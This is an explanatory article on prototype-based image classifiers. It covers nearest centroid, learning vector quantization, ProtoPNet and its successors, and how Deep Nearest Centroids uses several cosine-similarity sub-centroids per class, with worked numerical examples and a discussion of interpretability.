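# Prototype-Based Image Classifiers and Deep Nearest Centroids: How Sub-Centroids Represent a Class and Make Decisions Inspectable

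## Classifying an image by comparing it with stored examples

A prototype-based image classifier is a machine-learning model that labels an image by measuring how close it is to stored representatives of each class, called prototypes. If the closest prototype belongs to the class "goldfinch", the model labels the image "goldfinch", and a person who doubts the label can look at the prototype. The idea goes back to the 1950s, long before neural networks dominated the field. In *Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2022) applied it to ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Their model, Deep Nearest Centroids, replaces the final layer used in most image networks with a few averages per class, called sub-centroids.

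### From pixels to a score

Most image classification models today have two parts, a backbone and a classifier. The backbone turns the image into a feature vector, a list of numbers (2,048 of them in the common network ResNet-50). The classifier then uses this list to pick a class. Every image becomes a list of the same length, so we can treat images as points in a feature space and measure the distance or angle between them.

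Prototype research mostly uses three families of backbone. ResNet is a deep stack of small sliding filters, with shortcuts that add each block's input to its output. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and mixes information between all of them. Swin is a transformer that confines this mixing to local windows and shifts the windows from layer to layer. Besides ImageNet, the usual test datasets are CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 60,000 tiny images, in 10 and 100 classes respectively, and CUB-200-2011, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species.

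The usual second part is the softmax classifier. For each class it holds a weight vector w and a single number b, the bias, and it scores the feature vector x as

s = w·x + b

where w·x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. To get probabilities, the classifier raises e to the power of each class's score and divides by the sum of these values over all classes. Suppose a toy backbone produces only two features and an image comes out as x = (2, 1). If "cat" has weights (1, −1), "dog" has weights (0.5, 1) and both biases are zero, the scores are 1 and 2, and "dog" gets a probability of about 73%. Training adjusts the weights, together with everything inside the backbone, so as to raise the probability of the correct class on the training images.

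A person can learn little from these weights. The first entry of the "dog" vector is 0.5, but nobody has named the first feature, so we can't tell what the 0.5 refers to. The vectors are also not unique. Adding (10, 10) to both changes the scores to 31 and 32, but the gap is still 1, so the probabilities don't change. The same is true of any other vector added to all classes, so the weights for "dog" mean nothing on their own. Wang and colleagues make the related criticism that the training loss depends only on how the scores compare with one another and doesn't directly constrain where the feature vectors lie.

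### Three older rules

The k-nearest neighbours method, which Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges developed in 1951, has no learned weights. It keeps every training example, finds the k examples closest to the new one and takes a vote among their labels. As the number of examples grows without limit, even the single nearest neighbour errs at most twice as often as the best possible classifier. But storing ResNet-50 features for all of ImageNet takes roughly ten gigabytes, and a plain search compares each query with every stored example. A blurred or mislabelled photograph also gets the same vote as a clear one, and Wang and colleagues note that the nearest neighbours may be poor representatives of their class.

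Nearest centroid goes to the other extreme. It averages the feature vectors of each class's training examples into one centroid and assigns a new image to the class whose centroid is closest. This looks like a different kind of rule from the softmax classifier's, but with ordinary (Euclidean) distance it is the same kind. Write m for a centroid. The squared distance from x to m is

‖x − m‖² = ‖x‖² − 2 m·x + ‖m‖²

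and the term ‖x‖² is the same for every class, so the class with the smallest distance is the class with the largest value of m·x − ½‖m‖². That is w·x + b again, with w = m and b = −½‖m‖². What changes is where the numbers come from. The weight vector is now the average of a known set of images, and anyone with the training data can recompute it.

However, a single average can represent a class poorly. Suppose half the photographs in the class "crab" show live animals, with features near (0, 10), and half show crabs on a plate, with features near (10, 0). The centroid is (5, 5), far from both groups. A live crab at (0, 10) is about 7.1 from this centroid but about 3.2 from another class's centroid at (3, 9), so the rule misclassifies it. Wang and colleagues blame the use of one centroid per class for the weak results of an earlier attempt to put nearest centroid into a deep network.

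Learning vector quantization keeps a few prototypes per class and moves them during training. Teuvo Kohonen proposed it in 1986, according to *Complex-valued embeddings of generic proximity data* (2020). *A Review of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers* (Nova and Estévez, 2015) describes the first version, in which each training example moves only the prototype closest to it. The prototype moves a small fraction of the way towards the example if they share a label, and the same amount away if they do not. For example, if the fraction is one tenth and the closest prototype to an example at (6, 4) is at (4, 4), the prototype moves to (4.2, 4) when the labels match and to (3.8, 4) when they differ.

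Kohonen's early rules were heuristics, with no overall quantity that training was sure to reduce. Nova and Estévez list the consequences: slow convergence, instability and a strong dependence on where the prototypes start. A later version, generalized learning vector quantization, supplies the missing quantity. Let d⁺ be the distance from an example to the nearest prototype of its own class and d⁻ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. Training then lowers a sum, over all examples, of a smooth increasing function of

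(d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻)

which runs from −1 to 1 and is negative exactly when the example is on the right side. The prototypes move by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains a neural network, so the two can in principle train together.

For ImageNet with ResNet-50 features, the stored material and what a user could inspect would be as follows.

| Classifier | What it stores | What a user can look at |
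|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1,000 learned weight vectors and 1,000 biases | The scores; the weights correspond to no image |
| k-nearest neighbours | About 1.28 million labelled feature vectors | The training images that voted |
| Nearest centroid | 1,000 class means | The distance to each mean, and the images behind the mean |
| Learning vector quantization | A few movable prototypes per class, their number usually fixed beforehand | The distance to the winning prototype, which has a picture only if the features are pixels |

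### Means, free vectors and real cases

In this literature, a "prototype" can be a mean, as in nearest centroid, a vector that training can place anywhere, as in learning vector quantization, or a real training case. The choice affects both accuracy and what a person sees. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, compared the options on 7,291 small grey images of handwritten digits from the US Postal Service.

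Bien and Tibshirani's own method selects real images as prototypes. It draws a ball of fixed radius around each candidate and looks for a small set of prototypes whose balls cover as many images of their own class, and as few of other classes, as possible. Finding the best set is computationally hard, so in practice the method adds one prototype at a time, always the one with the largest gain. Bien and Tibshirani compared about a hundred of the selected handwritten digits with about a hundred cluster averages. The averages, which were not digits anyone had written, looked blurrier and more alike. The selected images kept the variety, including sevens with and without a serif.

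Bien and Tibshirani concede that allowing prototypes to be placed anywhere can improve accuracy, especially when the data have many dimensions and no real example lies in a useful position. But they think this freedom makes prototypes harder to interpret. If each data point represents an English word, a prototype that mixes hundreds of words is of little use to a reader.

Real images still worked well as prototypes for the digits. The best selection misclassified 2.49% of 2,007 test images, against 3.09% for a nearest-neighbour rule that kept the whole training set. This difference of about a dozen images probably overstates the method's advantage, because the authors picked the best point on a curve of test errors, and they note that another group had got 2.6% from nearest neighbours on the same data. The best selection was also large. It held 3,372 images, and each of the last 2,914 chosen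 covered only itself. The variation in the number of prototypes per digit may be the more useful result. The digit 1 needed only seven of its 1,005 training images, while the digit 0 needed 493 of 1,194, because people write zeros in many more ways.

Prototypes also differ in scope. Some represent a whole image or object and can be used to find which known goldfinch a bird resembles. Others, called prototypical parts, represent a region, such as a bird's head, and a model that uses them adds up evidence from several regions. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, trace work on prototypical parts to ProtoPNet, a model from 2019. Deep Nearest Centroids uses whole-image prototypes when it classifies photographs.

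### Explaining afterwards or by construction

Explaining why a softmax classifier called a photograph a husky requires a second method, which produces a post hoc explanation. A common example is the saliency map, which highlights the pixels where a small change would most affect the score. In an inherently interpretable model, the explanation is the computation that produced the answer. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) uses nearly the same definition for text models. Wang and colleagues call inherent interpretability "ad-hoc explainability", which is confusing because they use the term to mean the opposite of post hoc.

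The best-known case for building models of the second kind comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She begins by arguing that if an explanation agreed completely with the original model, it would be equivalent to that model, and nobody would need the original. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and its user does not know which. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten.

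An explanation can match a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model makes them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she discusses, so an explanation based on race could match most of the predictions even though the model never used race. She also shows two saliency maps made from the same photograph of a dog, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look essentially the same. The maps show which part of the picture mattered, but not what the network did with it.

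Rudin's alternative for images is a network that compares parts of the picture with prototypes and bases its answer on the similarities. She rejects the common belief that such models must be less accurate. Her logical point is strongest against explanations that are themselves simplified models of the first model, and weaker against a tool that answers one narrow question correctly. Such tools are still debated. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) notes many negative results about explanations of single predictions, but still looks for conditions under which they are worth having.

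In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) warns that researchers use "interpretable" to mean several different things. Lipton separates post hoc explanation from transparency and divides transparency into three kinds. A model is simulatable if a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. It has algorithmic transparency if we understand the training procedure well enough to know, for example, that it will reach a unique solution.

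Nearest centroid on top of a deep backbone meets some of these criteria better than others. Averaging is fully transparent, unlike the training of the backbone. Each distance is easy to understand, but nobody will work through a thousand of them in 2,048 dimensions by hand. The rule is not decomposable, because Lipton requires the inputs themselves to be interpretable, and here they are 2,048 unnamed numbers.

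Lipton also describes a post hoc method that is easy to confuse with a prototype model. An ordinary network classifies the image with its softmax layer, and a separate step then finds the training images whose feature vectors lie closest to the new one. The user sees the image beside similar photographs, just as with k-nearest neighbours, but these photographs played no part in the decision, and the classifier's answer may differ from the one they suggest. To tell the two cases apart, a user has to know how the model computes its answer. Lipton does not dismiss such displays, since they don't reduce accuracy and people mostly explain their own decisions after the fact too, but cautions that a plausible explanation can mislead.

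### The rule and the features beneath it

A user may want to inspect both the model's decision rule and the features it uses. Inspecting the rule means seeing which stored items the model compared with the image, how close each one was, and how the distances led to the answer. Inspecting the features means finding out which image properties affect the numbers in the feature vector, and so why two images came out close together. Prototype models let users inspect the rule, but this does not by itself explain the features.

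Kohonen's learning vector quantization often works directly on the measurements, so its prototypes lie in the same space as the data. *Supervised Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2020) gives this as the reason people can interpret the method. If the data are pixels, a prototype is a picture, and the distance between two pictures is a sum of brightness differences that anyone can check. Deep networks classify far better than such pixel distances because the backbone replaces brightness with more useful features, but nobody has written down what those features are. When a model matches a bird to a stored goldfinch, the match could come from the colour, the shape, the texture of the feathers or the twig the bird sits on. Elhadri and colleagues list this ambiguity among the open problems of part-based models. Replacing an average with a real photograph gives the user something to look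 at but does not show which visual property produced the match.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make a similar distinction between causal and semantic faithfulness. They work at Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models and so has an interest in the definition. Causal faithfulness requires that the variables in an explanation take part in the computation and that the explanation correctly predicts what happens when someone changes them. Semantic faithfulness requires that the human description of each variable be right and that the described variables account for enough of the output. A model can be causally faithful without being semantically faithful. In their example, a variable labeled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender, so the label is incomplete even though the variable's effect on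 the output is known exactly.

The Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model, an image model from 2025, has readable rules for its classes, but a single feature in those rules can respond to unrelated things. The model describes each class by at most five features, each either present or absent in the description, so a person can read the rule at a glance. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) trained it on a mixture of bird and car photographs and found single features that responded to both certain birds and certain cars. They then split each feature by clustering the network's internal activations, without using information about which collection each image came from, and the clusters separated birds from cars perfectly.

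The mixing also affected the model's output. Norrenbrock and colleagues had the model return a set of candidate classes large enough to include the right one at a chosen rate. On ImageNet, at a rate of 88%, splitting the features reduced the sets to 66% of their original size. The original model had included some wrong classes because a feature they shared with the right class was responding to something else.

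## Prototypical parts: how ProtoPNet compares regions of an image

A prototype inside a deep network is a list of numbers, so a person needs to see it as a picture to judge whether a new photograph resembles it. Early work trained a second network to generate that picture. ProtoPNet, which most later work on prototypical parts builds on, instead shows a region of a real training photograph.

### Drawing prototypes with a decoder

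*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier built around an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a feature vector, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that vector. For MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, the encoder reduced each image from 784 pixels to 40 numbers. The model's 15 prototypes were points in the same 40-dimensional space, so the decoder could turn them into images too.

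To classify a digit, the model measures the squared distance from its feature vector to each of 15 prototypes, multiplies the distances by learned weights, and passes the sum for each class to a softmax. It works largely by elimination, choosing the class whose score is lowered least. For example, the prototype that looks like a 0 has a weight of −25.66 for the class 0, so an image far from this prototype gets a much lower score for that class. Most prototypes have their strongest negative weight for the digit they resemble, but one that looks like a 2 has weights of −4.82 for 7, −4.14 for 8 and only −2.69 for 2, so a person who saw only its drawing would misjudge what it does.

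Training lowers the classification error, the error of the rebuilt images and two further terms. The first term pulls every prototype towards at least one encoded training image, so that the drawn prototype looks real. The second pulls every encoded training image towards at least one prototype, which spreads the prototypes out. Li and colleagues tested both terms on the task of naming the viewing angle of computer-rendered cars. Without the first term, the drawn prototypes no longer looked like real images, and without the second, some of them looked nearly alike.

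The design classified 99.22% of the test digits correctly, against 99.23% for an ordinary network of similar complexity. But Li and colleagues tested it only on digits, rendered cars and small grey pictures of clothing. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), from largely the same group, reports that the decoder fails to produce realistic prototypes when it is trained on natural photographs. The earlier results suggest one reason. The decoder drew all the cars in the same average colour, and its drawings of clothes lost stripes, collars and texture. A classifier can tell a shirt from a boot without these details, but many bird species differ in details of this kind.

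### From a photograph to a score

Chen and colleagues dropped the decoder in ProtoPNet, published in its final form in 2019. Each prototype ends training as the feature vector of one region of one training photograph, and that region serves as the prototype's picture. ProtoPNet's prototypes represent parts of images, whereas those of Li and colleagues represented whole images.

The main test used CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 200 bird species, with each photograph cropped to the bird. The backbone turns a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 7 by 7 grid of feature vectors, so each cell corresponds to a square about 32 pixels wide. Each vector holds 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version. The model stores ten prototypes per species, 2,000 in all, each the same length as a feature vector. It measures the distance d between every prototype and each of the 49 cells, which makes 98,000 comparisons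 per photograph.

A small distance should count as strong evidence, so the model converts each distance into a similarity score:

log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when d is zero. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores about 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6, a distance of 1 scores 0.7 and a distance of 10 scores 0.1. The score falls steeply as d increases from zero and then levels off, so a few close matches count for much more than many weak ones.

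Each prototype now has 49 scores, one per cell. Enlarging this grid of scores to the size of the photograph gives a heat map of where the prototype matched. To classify the image, the model keeps only each prototype's highest score and multiplies it by a weight for each class. It then adds up the results for each class across all prototypes and applies a softmax to the totals.

Chen and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. One prototype of that species, taken from the head of a training bird, matches best at the new bird's head, with a score of 6.499. Another, taken from a wing, matches best at the wing, with a score of 4.392. If ε is again 0.0001, these scores correspond to distances of about 0.04 and 0.11, so the wing is roughly three times as far from its prototype as the head is. With a weight of 1 each, the two matches add about 10.9 points to the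 total for "red-bellied woodpecker". The model adds up the scores for the species' other prototypes and for those of the other 199 species in the same way, and the red-bellied woodpecker's total is the highest.

A user can check this by seeing which regions matched, what they matched and how much each match added to the score. A researcher can produce something similar for an ordinary network by finding the training patches that most strongly activate one of its filters. Chen and colleagues object that such patches take no part in the computation, a weakness shared by the nearest-photograph displays that Lipton describes.

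Keeping only the highest score also discards information. ProtoPNet records that a wing bar is present somewhere, but not whether there are two or whether they lie below the head. Elhadri and colleagues list the inability to count parts or represent relations between them among the limits of the whole family of models.

### Three stages of training

ProtoPNet needs only the species label of each photograph, so nobody has to mark where the heads and wings are. Training runs in three stages, which can repeat.

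The first stage adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together by gradient descent, while the weights of the last layer stay fixed. A prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class, so a goldfinch that resembles a warbler prototype loses points for "goldfinch". Besides the classification error, this stage lowers two costs:

- The cluster cost is the squared distance between an image and the nearest prototype of its own class, measured at the image's best-matching cell and averaged over the training images. Lowering it ensures that each image has at least one region close to at least one prototype of the right class.
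- The separation cost is the same quantity for the prototypes of all other classes, with a minus sign. Lowering it pushes the regions of an image away from the wrong prototypes. Chen and colleagues introduced this term, and it favours parts that are typical of one species and absent from the rest.

At the end of this stage, the prototypes are still vectors that aren't tied to any part of an image. The second stage, projection, replaces each one with the closest feature vector from any region of the training photographs of its class. To display the result, the program runs the matching photograph through the model, enlarges the heat map and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of its values. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, point out that this display assumes the backbone has kept each feature in its original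 place in the image.

The third stage refits only the last layer. With the backbone and prototypes fixed, the problem is convex, so gradient methods cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. A penalty pushes the weights between each prototype and the classes it does not represent from −0.5 towards zero. Chen and colleagues want to avoid reasoning such as "this is a sparrow because it does not look like a warbler", which tells a user little.

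In practice, a trained model can still use some negative reasoning. Schlinge and colleagues could not get enough of these weights to vanish when the weights were initialized at −0.5, so they initialized them at zero. Even then, their trained models for the bird data had about one negative weight for every four positive ones, although this ratio varied a lot between runs.

### What the projection theorem guarantees

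Projection moves the prototypes, so it could also change the model's answers. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the damage for any image that the model classified correctly beforehand. The proof needs several assumptions:

- Every class has the same number of prototypes, and each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the others.
- The region of the image closest to a prototype before projection is still the closest afterwards.
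- Each prototype moves only a short way compared with its distance from that region.
- The image lies fairly close to the prototypes of its own class.

Under these conditions, the score of the correct class can fall by at most a fixed amount, and the score of any other class can rise by at most the same amount. If the correct class led by at least twice this amount, the model still predicts it.

The fixed amount is m·log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), where m is the number of prototypes per class and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how far the prototypes may move. The product inside the logarithm is always more than 2, so with ten prototypes per class the amount is at least 6.9 and the required lead is at least 13.9. After the softmax, a lead of 13.9 gives the correct species about a million times the probability of the runner-up, so the theorem applies only to extremely confident predictions.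 The theorem also requires the weights for other classes to be 0, but they are −0.5 during the first round of training.

However, the bound is loose. It stays near 6.9 even when the prototypes hardly move and the scores can hardly change. Measurements give a better reason to trust projection. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, applied the same step to a related model, ProtoTree. The average prototype moved only 0.002, and accuracy on the birds was 82.19% before and 82.20% after. Prototypes in other models may lie further from any real patch.

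### What later designs set out to repair

ProtoPNet's accuracy on the cropped birds was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the same backbones with an ordinary last layer, and most of its successors were designed to improve the explanation as well as the accuracy. The first aim was to reduce the number of prototypes. In tests by Schlinge and colleagues, about 1,350 of the 2,000 prototypes had at least a tenth of the highest similarity score for an average bird photograph, which is too many for anyone to read through.

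ProtoTree arranges the prototypes in a decision tree. Each branching point holds one prototype, and an image goes one way if the part is present and the other way if it is absent. The finished tree needs about 200 prototypes for the 200 species, and a typical image passes through about eight of them. In one example, the tree classifies a bird as a scarlet tanager because it has a red chest and a black wing and lacks a black stripe near the eye. The short path makes mistakes in the training data easy to spot. Nauta and colleagues found a tree that distinguished grey catbirds from black terns using a green leaf, because the photographs of terns mostly show sky or water.

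Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, object that a path through the tree may rely entirely on features the image lacks. A model could call a bird a sparrow because it has no red feathers, no long beak and no wide wings, but this also describes many other species. Their model, ProtoPool, reduces the number of prototypes by sharing them between classes. For the birds, it has a pool of 202 prototypes, and each species uses at most ten. Prothonotary and Wilson's warblers, for example, share several prototypes for yellow feathers. Each assignment of a prototype to a species starts out spread across the whole pool and gradually narrows to one prototype during training.

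ProtoPool also changes the similarity score to discourage matches with the background. A prototype of plain sky can match almost every cell of a photograph and get a high maximum score. ProtoPool therefore subtracts the average score over the grid from the maximum, which leaves almost nothing for a prototype that matches everywhere. In one example, a prototype for striped wings has a maximum of 6.10 and an average of 0.52, so it keeps most of its score. Still, when Schlinge and colleagues retrained three models on the birds, ProtoPool's prototypes overlapped the background most. They suggest that this is because backgrounds are easy to share between classes, and ProtoPool's classes draw on a shared pool of prototypes.

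When prototypes are entangled, a user cannot separate the effect of one from that of another. *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with TesNet, which adds one loss term that pushes the prototypes of a class towards right angles with one another in feature space and another that keeps the classes apart.

*Deformable ProtoPNet* (Donnelly, Barnett and Chen, 2021) addresses the rigid shape of prototypes, since a square patch cut from a perching bird fits a flying one badly. Its prototypes consist of four or nine small parts, and the model predicts from the image how far to shift each part before comparing it. *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024) introduces ProtoViT, which uses movable parts in a vision transformer and lets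 the number of parts vary between prototypes.

PIP-Net, from 2023, is designed to learn prototypes that correspond better to real object parts. Schlinge and colleagues describe each position in the backbone's feature vectors as one prototype, with no separately stored vectors. A softmax pushes each cell of the grid towards a single prototype. During training, the model learns to assign two altered versions of the same image patch to the same prototype, so that changes in brightness or colour matter less. All weights in its last layer are positive. In the same tests, it used about 860 prototypes for the birds, with about 68 active in an average photograph. Elhadri and colleagues add that it can abstain when nothing matches.

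### Several prototypes on the same part

Researchers have repeatedly found that several of a species' ten ProtoPNet prototypes represent the same visual feature instead of different ones. In the supplementary material to the TesNet paper, Wang, Liu and colleagues compared the directions of the prototypes in feature space and found that ProtoPNet's were correlated with one another, while TesNet's were almost uncorrelated. Schlinge and colleagues measured both the position of the best matches in the photograph and the distance between prototypes, and ProtoPNet did poorly on both. Elhadri and colleagues attribute the redundancy to giving each class a fixed number of prototypes.

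The training objective offers a more specific explanation. The cluster cost is low when each image has a region close to at least one prototype of its class. If every goldfinch photograph shows a wing, a single wing prototype can keep this cost low for the whole species. The separation cost concerns only the prototypes of other classes. Neither cost therefore pushes the other nine goldfinch prototypes toward different parts of the bird, and if the wing is the best clue to the species, the classification error may draw them there too. Li's model was partly protected against this because its prototypes had to cover whole images that differed from one another.

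Redundant prototypes make an explanation look better supported than it is. If six prototypes match the same wing and each contributes 4 points, the explanation lists six matches worth 24 points in total, although they all rest on the same piece of evidence.

*Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) reports a class for which six of the ten ProtoPNet prototypes lie on nearly identical wing patterns. For the American goldfinch, five of the ten lie on the background. The paper's remedy, Diversity-Aware Prototype Learning, inserts a self-attention layer between the backbone and the prototypes. The layer recomputes the vector in each cell as a weighted mixture of the vectors in all cells. It has ten heads, each of which learns a different mixture. The model compares the first prototype of every species only with the output of the first head, the second only with the output of the second, and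 so on, so two prototypes of the same species are never compared with the same features.

Two heads can still learn to emphasise the same part, such as a wing. Lin and Wright acknowledge this and add a contrastive loss, which penalises a head's output unless it matches its own prototypes better than those of other heads by a set margin. When they almost switched this loss off, their measure of how well the prototypes cover the bird fell from 0.600 to 0.523. Another loss penalises a prototype when too much of its heat map lies outside the bird, so this version needs masks marking which pixels belong to the bird, in addition to species labels.

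Lin and Wright introduce two scores based on the 15 body parts that annotators marked in the bird photographs. Coverage combines the share of prototypes that land on a marked part with the share of marked parts that have at least one prototype. Diversity starts at 1 and falls when prototypes on the same part overlap or when most of the prototypes land on a few parts. The comparison includes ProtoPShare, which merges similar prototypes of a trained ProtoPNet, and PixPNet, which ties prototypes more closely to individual pixels. All models used the same type of backbone.

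| Model | Diversity | Coverage | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPShare | 0.184 | 0.594 | 74.40% |
| ProtoPNet | 0.152 | 0.443 | 76.13% |
| PixPNet | 0.450 | 0.250 | 76.68% |
| Diversity-Aware Prototype Learning | 0.277 | 0.589 | 81.57% |
| The same, with bird masks | 0.427 | 0.596 | 81.69% |

The version with masks has the highest accuracy and, by a small margin, the highest Coverage. Only PixPNet, whose prototypes often miss the marked parts, has higher Diversity. But slightly more than half of the gain in Diversity over ProtoPNet came from the masks, not from the separate heads the method is named for. Lin and Wright left out TesNet, whose orthogonality loss targets the same fault, as well as ProtoPool and PIP-Net, so their table doesn't show whether separate heads work better than those simpler remedies.

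The results are less clear on a second task, FaceForensics++, a collection of real and manipulated videos of faces. Eight of ten ProtoPNet prototypes fell on the background and the other two on the cheeks. The new method spread its prototypes over six regions of the face and raised Coverage from 0.288 to as much as 0.654. However, adding masks in the setting used for the birds lowered Coverage from 0.567 to 0.478. The paper reports Diversity with masks as 0.442 in the text but 0.318 in the table, and the lower value would be almost no improvement on ProtoPNet's 0.312.

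Removing background prototypes altogether may not be the right aim. Chen and colleagues proposed deleting prototypes whose closest training patches come from a mixture of classes, since these usually show background. Schlinge and colleagues deleted about 110 of 2,000 bird prototypes this way. Accuracy fell by about one point, which is within the variation between their runs, and the share of background in the remaining explanations hardly changed. Lin and Wright got their best accuracy, 82.02%, when they let up to a quarter of a prototype's heat map fall outside the bird without penalty, compared with 80.79% at a limit of 1%. They think a strict limit excludes useful features at the bird's outline.

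Another proposal in the survey by Elhadri and colleagues aims to reduce redundancy by grouping similar patches into clusters and using the average of each cluster as a prototype. Deep Nearest Centroids also builds its prototypes by clustering and averaging, but from whole images.

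## How Deep Nearest Centroids assigns an image to a class

Deep Nearest Centroids stores the same number of sub-centroids for every class and labels an image with the class of the nearest one. On ImageNet each class has four, so the model compares an image with 4,000 stored vectors. To label individual pixels in the ADE20K dataset, which has 150 classes, it uses ten per class, or 1,500 in all.

### The formula

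Write x for the feature vector of the image, K for the number of sub-centroids per class and p(c, k) for sub-centroid number k of class c. Wang and colleagues define the predicted class as the c in the pair

(c, k) that minimises d(x, p(c, k))

where the search runs over all classes and all K sub-centroids of each. The distance d is

d(u, v) = −u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is the negative of the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It equals −1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they point in opposite directions. A distance that can be negative looks odd, but it ranks the sub-centroids just as ordinary distance would. For vectors of length 1, ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2u·v, so the sub-centroid at the smallest angle is also the closest in the usual sense.

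The pseudo-code in the paper's appendix seems to do the opposite of the formula. It multiplies the image's feature vector with every sub-centroid and keeps the largest dot product in each class as the score of that class. The two versions agree because, for vectors of length 1, d is simply −u·v, and the smallest of several negated numbers is the negative of the largest:

min over k of (−x·p(c, k)) = −max over k of (x·p(c, k))

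If a class has dot products of 0.9 and 0.4, the distances are −0.9 and −0.4, and both versions select the first sub-centroid.

The agreement depends on the vectors' lengths. The average of unit vectors is shorter than 1 unless they are all identical. Its length is 0.996 for vectors at 0° and 10°, and 0.707 for vectors at 0° and 90°. Wang and colleagues normalise the features, but their pseudo-code does not rescale a sub-centroid after averaging. Without that step, the sub-centroid of a loose cluster would score lower than that of a tight cluster pointing in the same direction. In *Learning Intra-class Multimodal Distributions with Orthonormal Matrices*, Goto, Nakata and colleagues describe the same model with both vectors normalised, which makes the dot product a cosine similarity.

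The comparison takes little computation. With 2,048 features, 4,000 dot products take about 8 million multiplications. That is four times as many as a softmax layer needs, but a tiny fraction of the roughly 4 billion operations in ResNet-50. A nearest-neighbour search through all of ImageNet would take about 2.6 billion multiplications.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the backbone represents each image as a vector of two features, scaled to length 1. Each image is then a point on a circle and can be described by its angle. Class A has training examples at 0°, 10°, 80° and 90°, and class B has examples at 40° and 50°.

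The centroids of both classes point to 45°, so every image is equally similar to both. An image at 10° has a cosine similarity of cos 35° = 0.819 to each centroid, and an image at 50° has a similarity of cos 5° = 0.996 to each. One centroid per class therefore cannot be used to choose between these classes.

Now let each class have two sub-centroids, each rescaled to length 1. Class A's lie at 5° and 85°, and class B's lie at 40° and 50°. The similarities are as follows.

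| Image | A at 5° | A at 85° | B at 40° | B at 50° | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.996 | 0.259 | 0.866 | 0.766 | A |
| 50° | 0.707 | 0.819 | 0.985 | 1.000 | B |

The image at 10° gets the label A because the nearest sub-centroid, at 5°, belongs to class A. Class A's other sub-centroid is further from the image than any sub-centroid of class B, but this doesn't affect the label because the classifier compares only the closest sub-centroid from each class.

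The example slightly overstates the advantage of sub-centroids, because the tie comes from the cosine as much as from the averaging. Before rescaling, A's centroid is at (0.54, 0.54) and B's is at (0.70, 0.70). A's is shorter because its examples are more spread out, but cosine similarity ignores this difference in length. With ordinary distance, the image at 10° is 0.58 from A's centroid and 0.60 from B's, so it gets the right label, as do all six training examples.

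A single centroid per class also fails on other arrangements under either measure. *A Tutorial on Distance Metric Learning* (2018) illustrates one in which the centroids of two classes nearly coincide and both fall between the points of one class. Similarly, if class A has points at 0° and 180° on a circle around the origin and class B has points at 90° and 270°, both centroids are at the origin and no straight line separates the classes. Two sub-centroids per class label all four points correctly.

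### The shape of the boundaries

With one prototype per class, the boundary between A and B lies where the two similarities are equal:

x·p(A) = x·p(B), or x·(p(A) − p(B)) = 0

This is a straight line through the origin in two dimensions and a flat surface, or hyperplane, in 2,048. When a class has several prototypes, its score is the largest of several linear functions, so the boundary consists of flat pieces joined at an angle. Each piece lies halfway between one sub-centroid of A and one of B. In the first example above, the boundary is two rays at 22.5° and 67.5°. Class B gets the wedge between them, and class A gets the remaining 315° of the circle. If each class has four sub-centroids, there are 16 ways to pair one from A with one from B, but many pairs may contribute no piece because another sub-centroid is closer to the points halfway between them.

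The number of sub-centroids determines how closely the decision boundary can follow the training data. One per class gives the nearest-centroid rule, and one per training image would give the nearest-neighbour rule. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) treats classification by cluster means as a nearest-neighbour rule that stores means instead of examples, and shows that its boundary can be smoother than that of a vote among 20 neighbours.

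These are the shapes of the boundaries in feature space. In pixel space, the boundaries are curved even with a softmax classifier, because the backbone transforms the image nonlinearly before the last layer divides the feature space. If a class forms two separate groups, training can also remove the problem by changing the backbone until the groups merge.

Goto and colleagues argue that training with a single weight vector per class tends to pull the groups within a class together. If a class has groups at 5° and 85° and its weight vector is at 45°, each group is 40° away and has a cosine similarity of only 0.77 to the vector. Training can raise the class's score by moving both groups towards 45°. If each group has its own sub-centroid, its images can reach a similarity close to 1 without moving. A linear boundary can leave both clusters of a class on the correct side, but training does little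 to keep them apart. Wang and colleagues put this more strongly, writing that softmax classifiers "essentially assume" that each class has a single cluster.

### Only the best match counts

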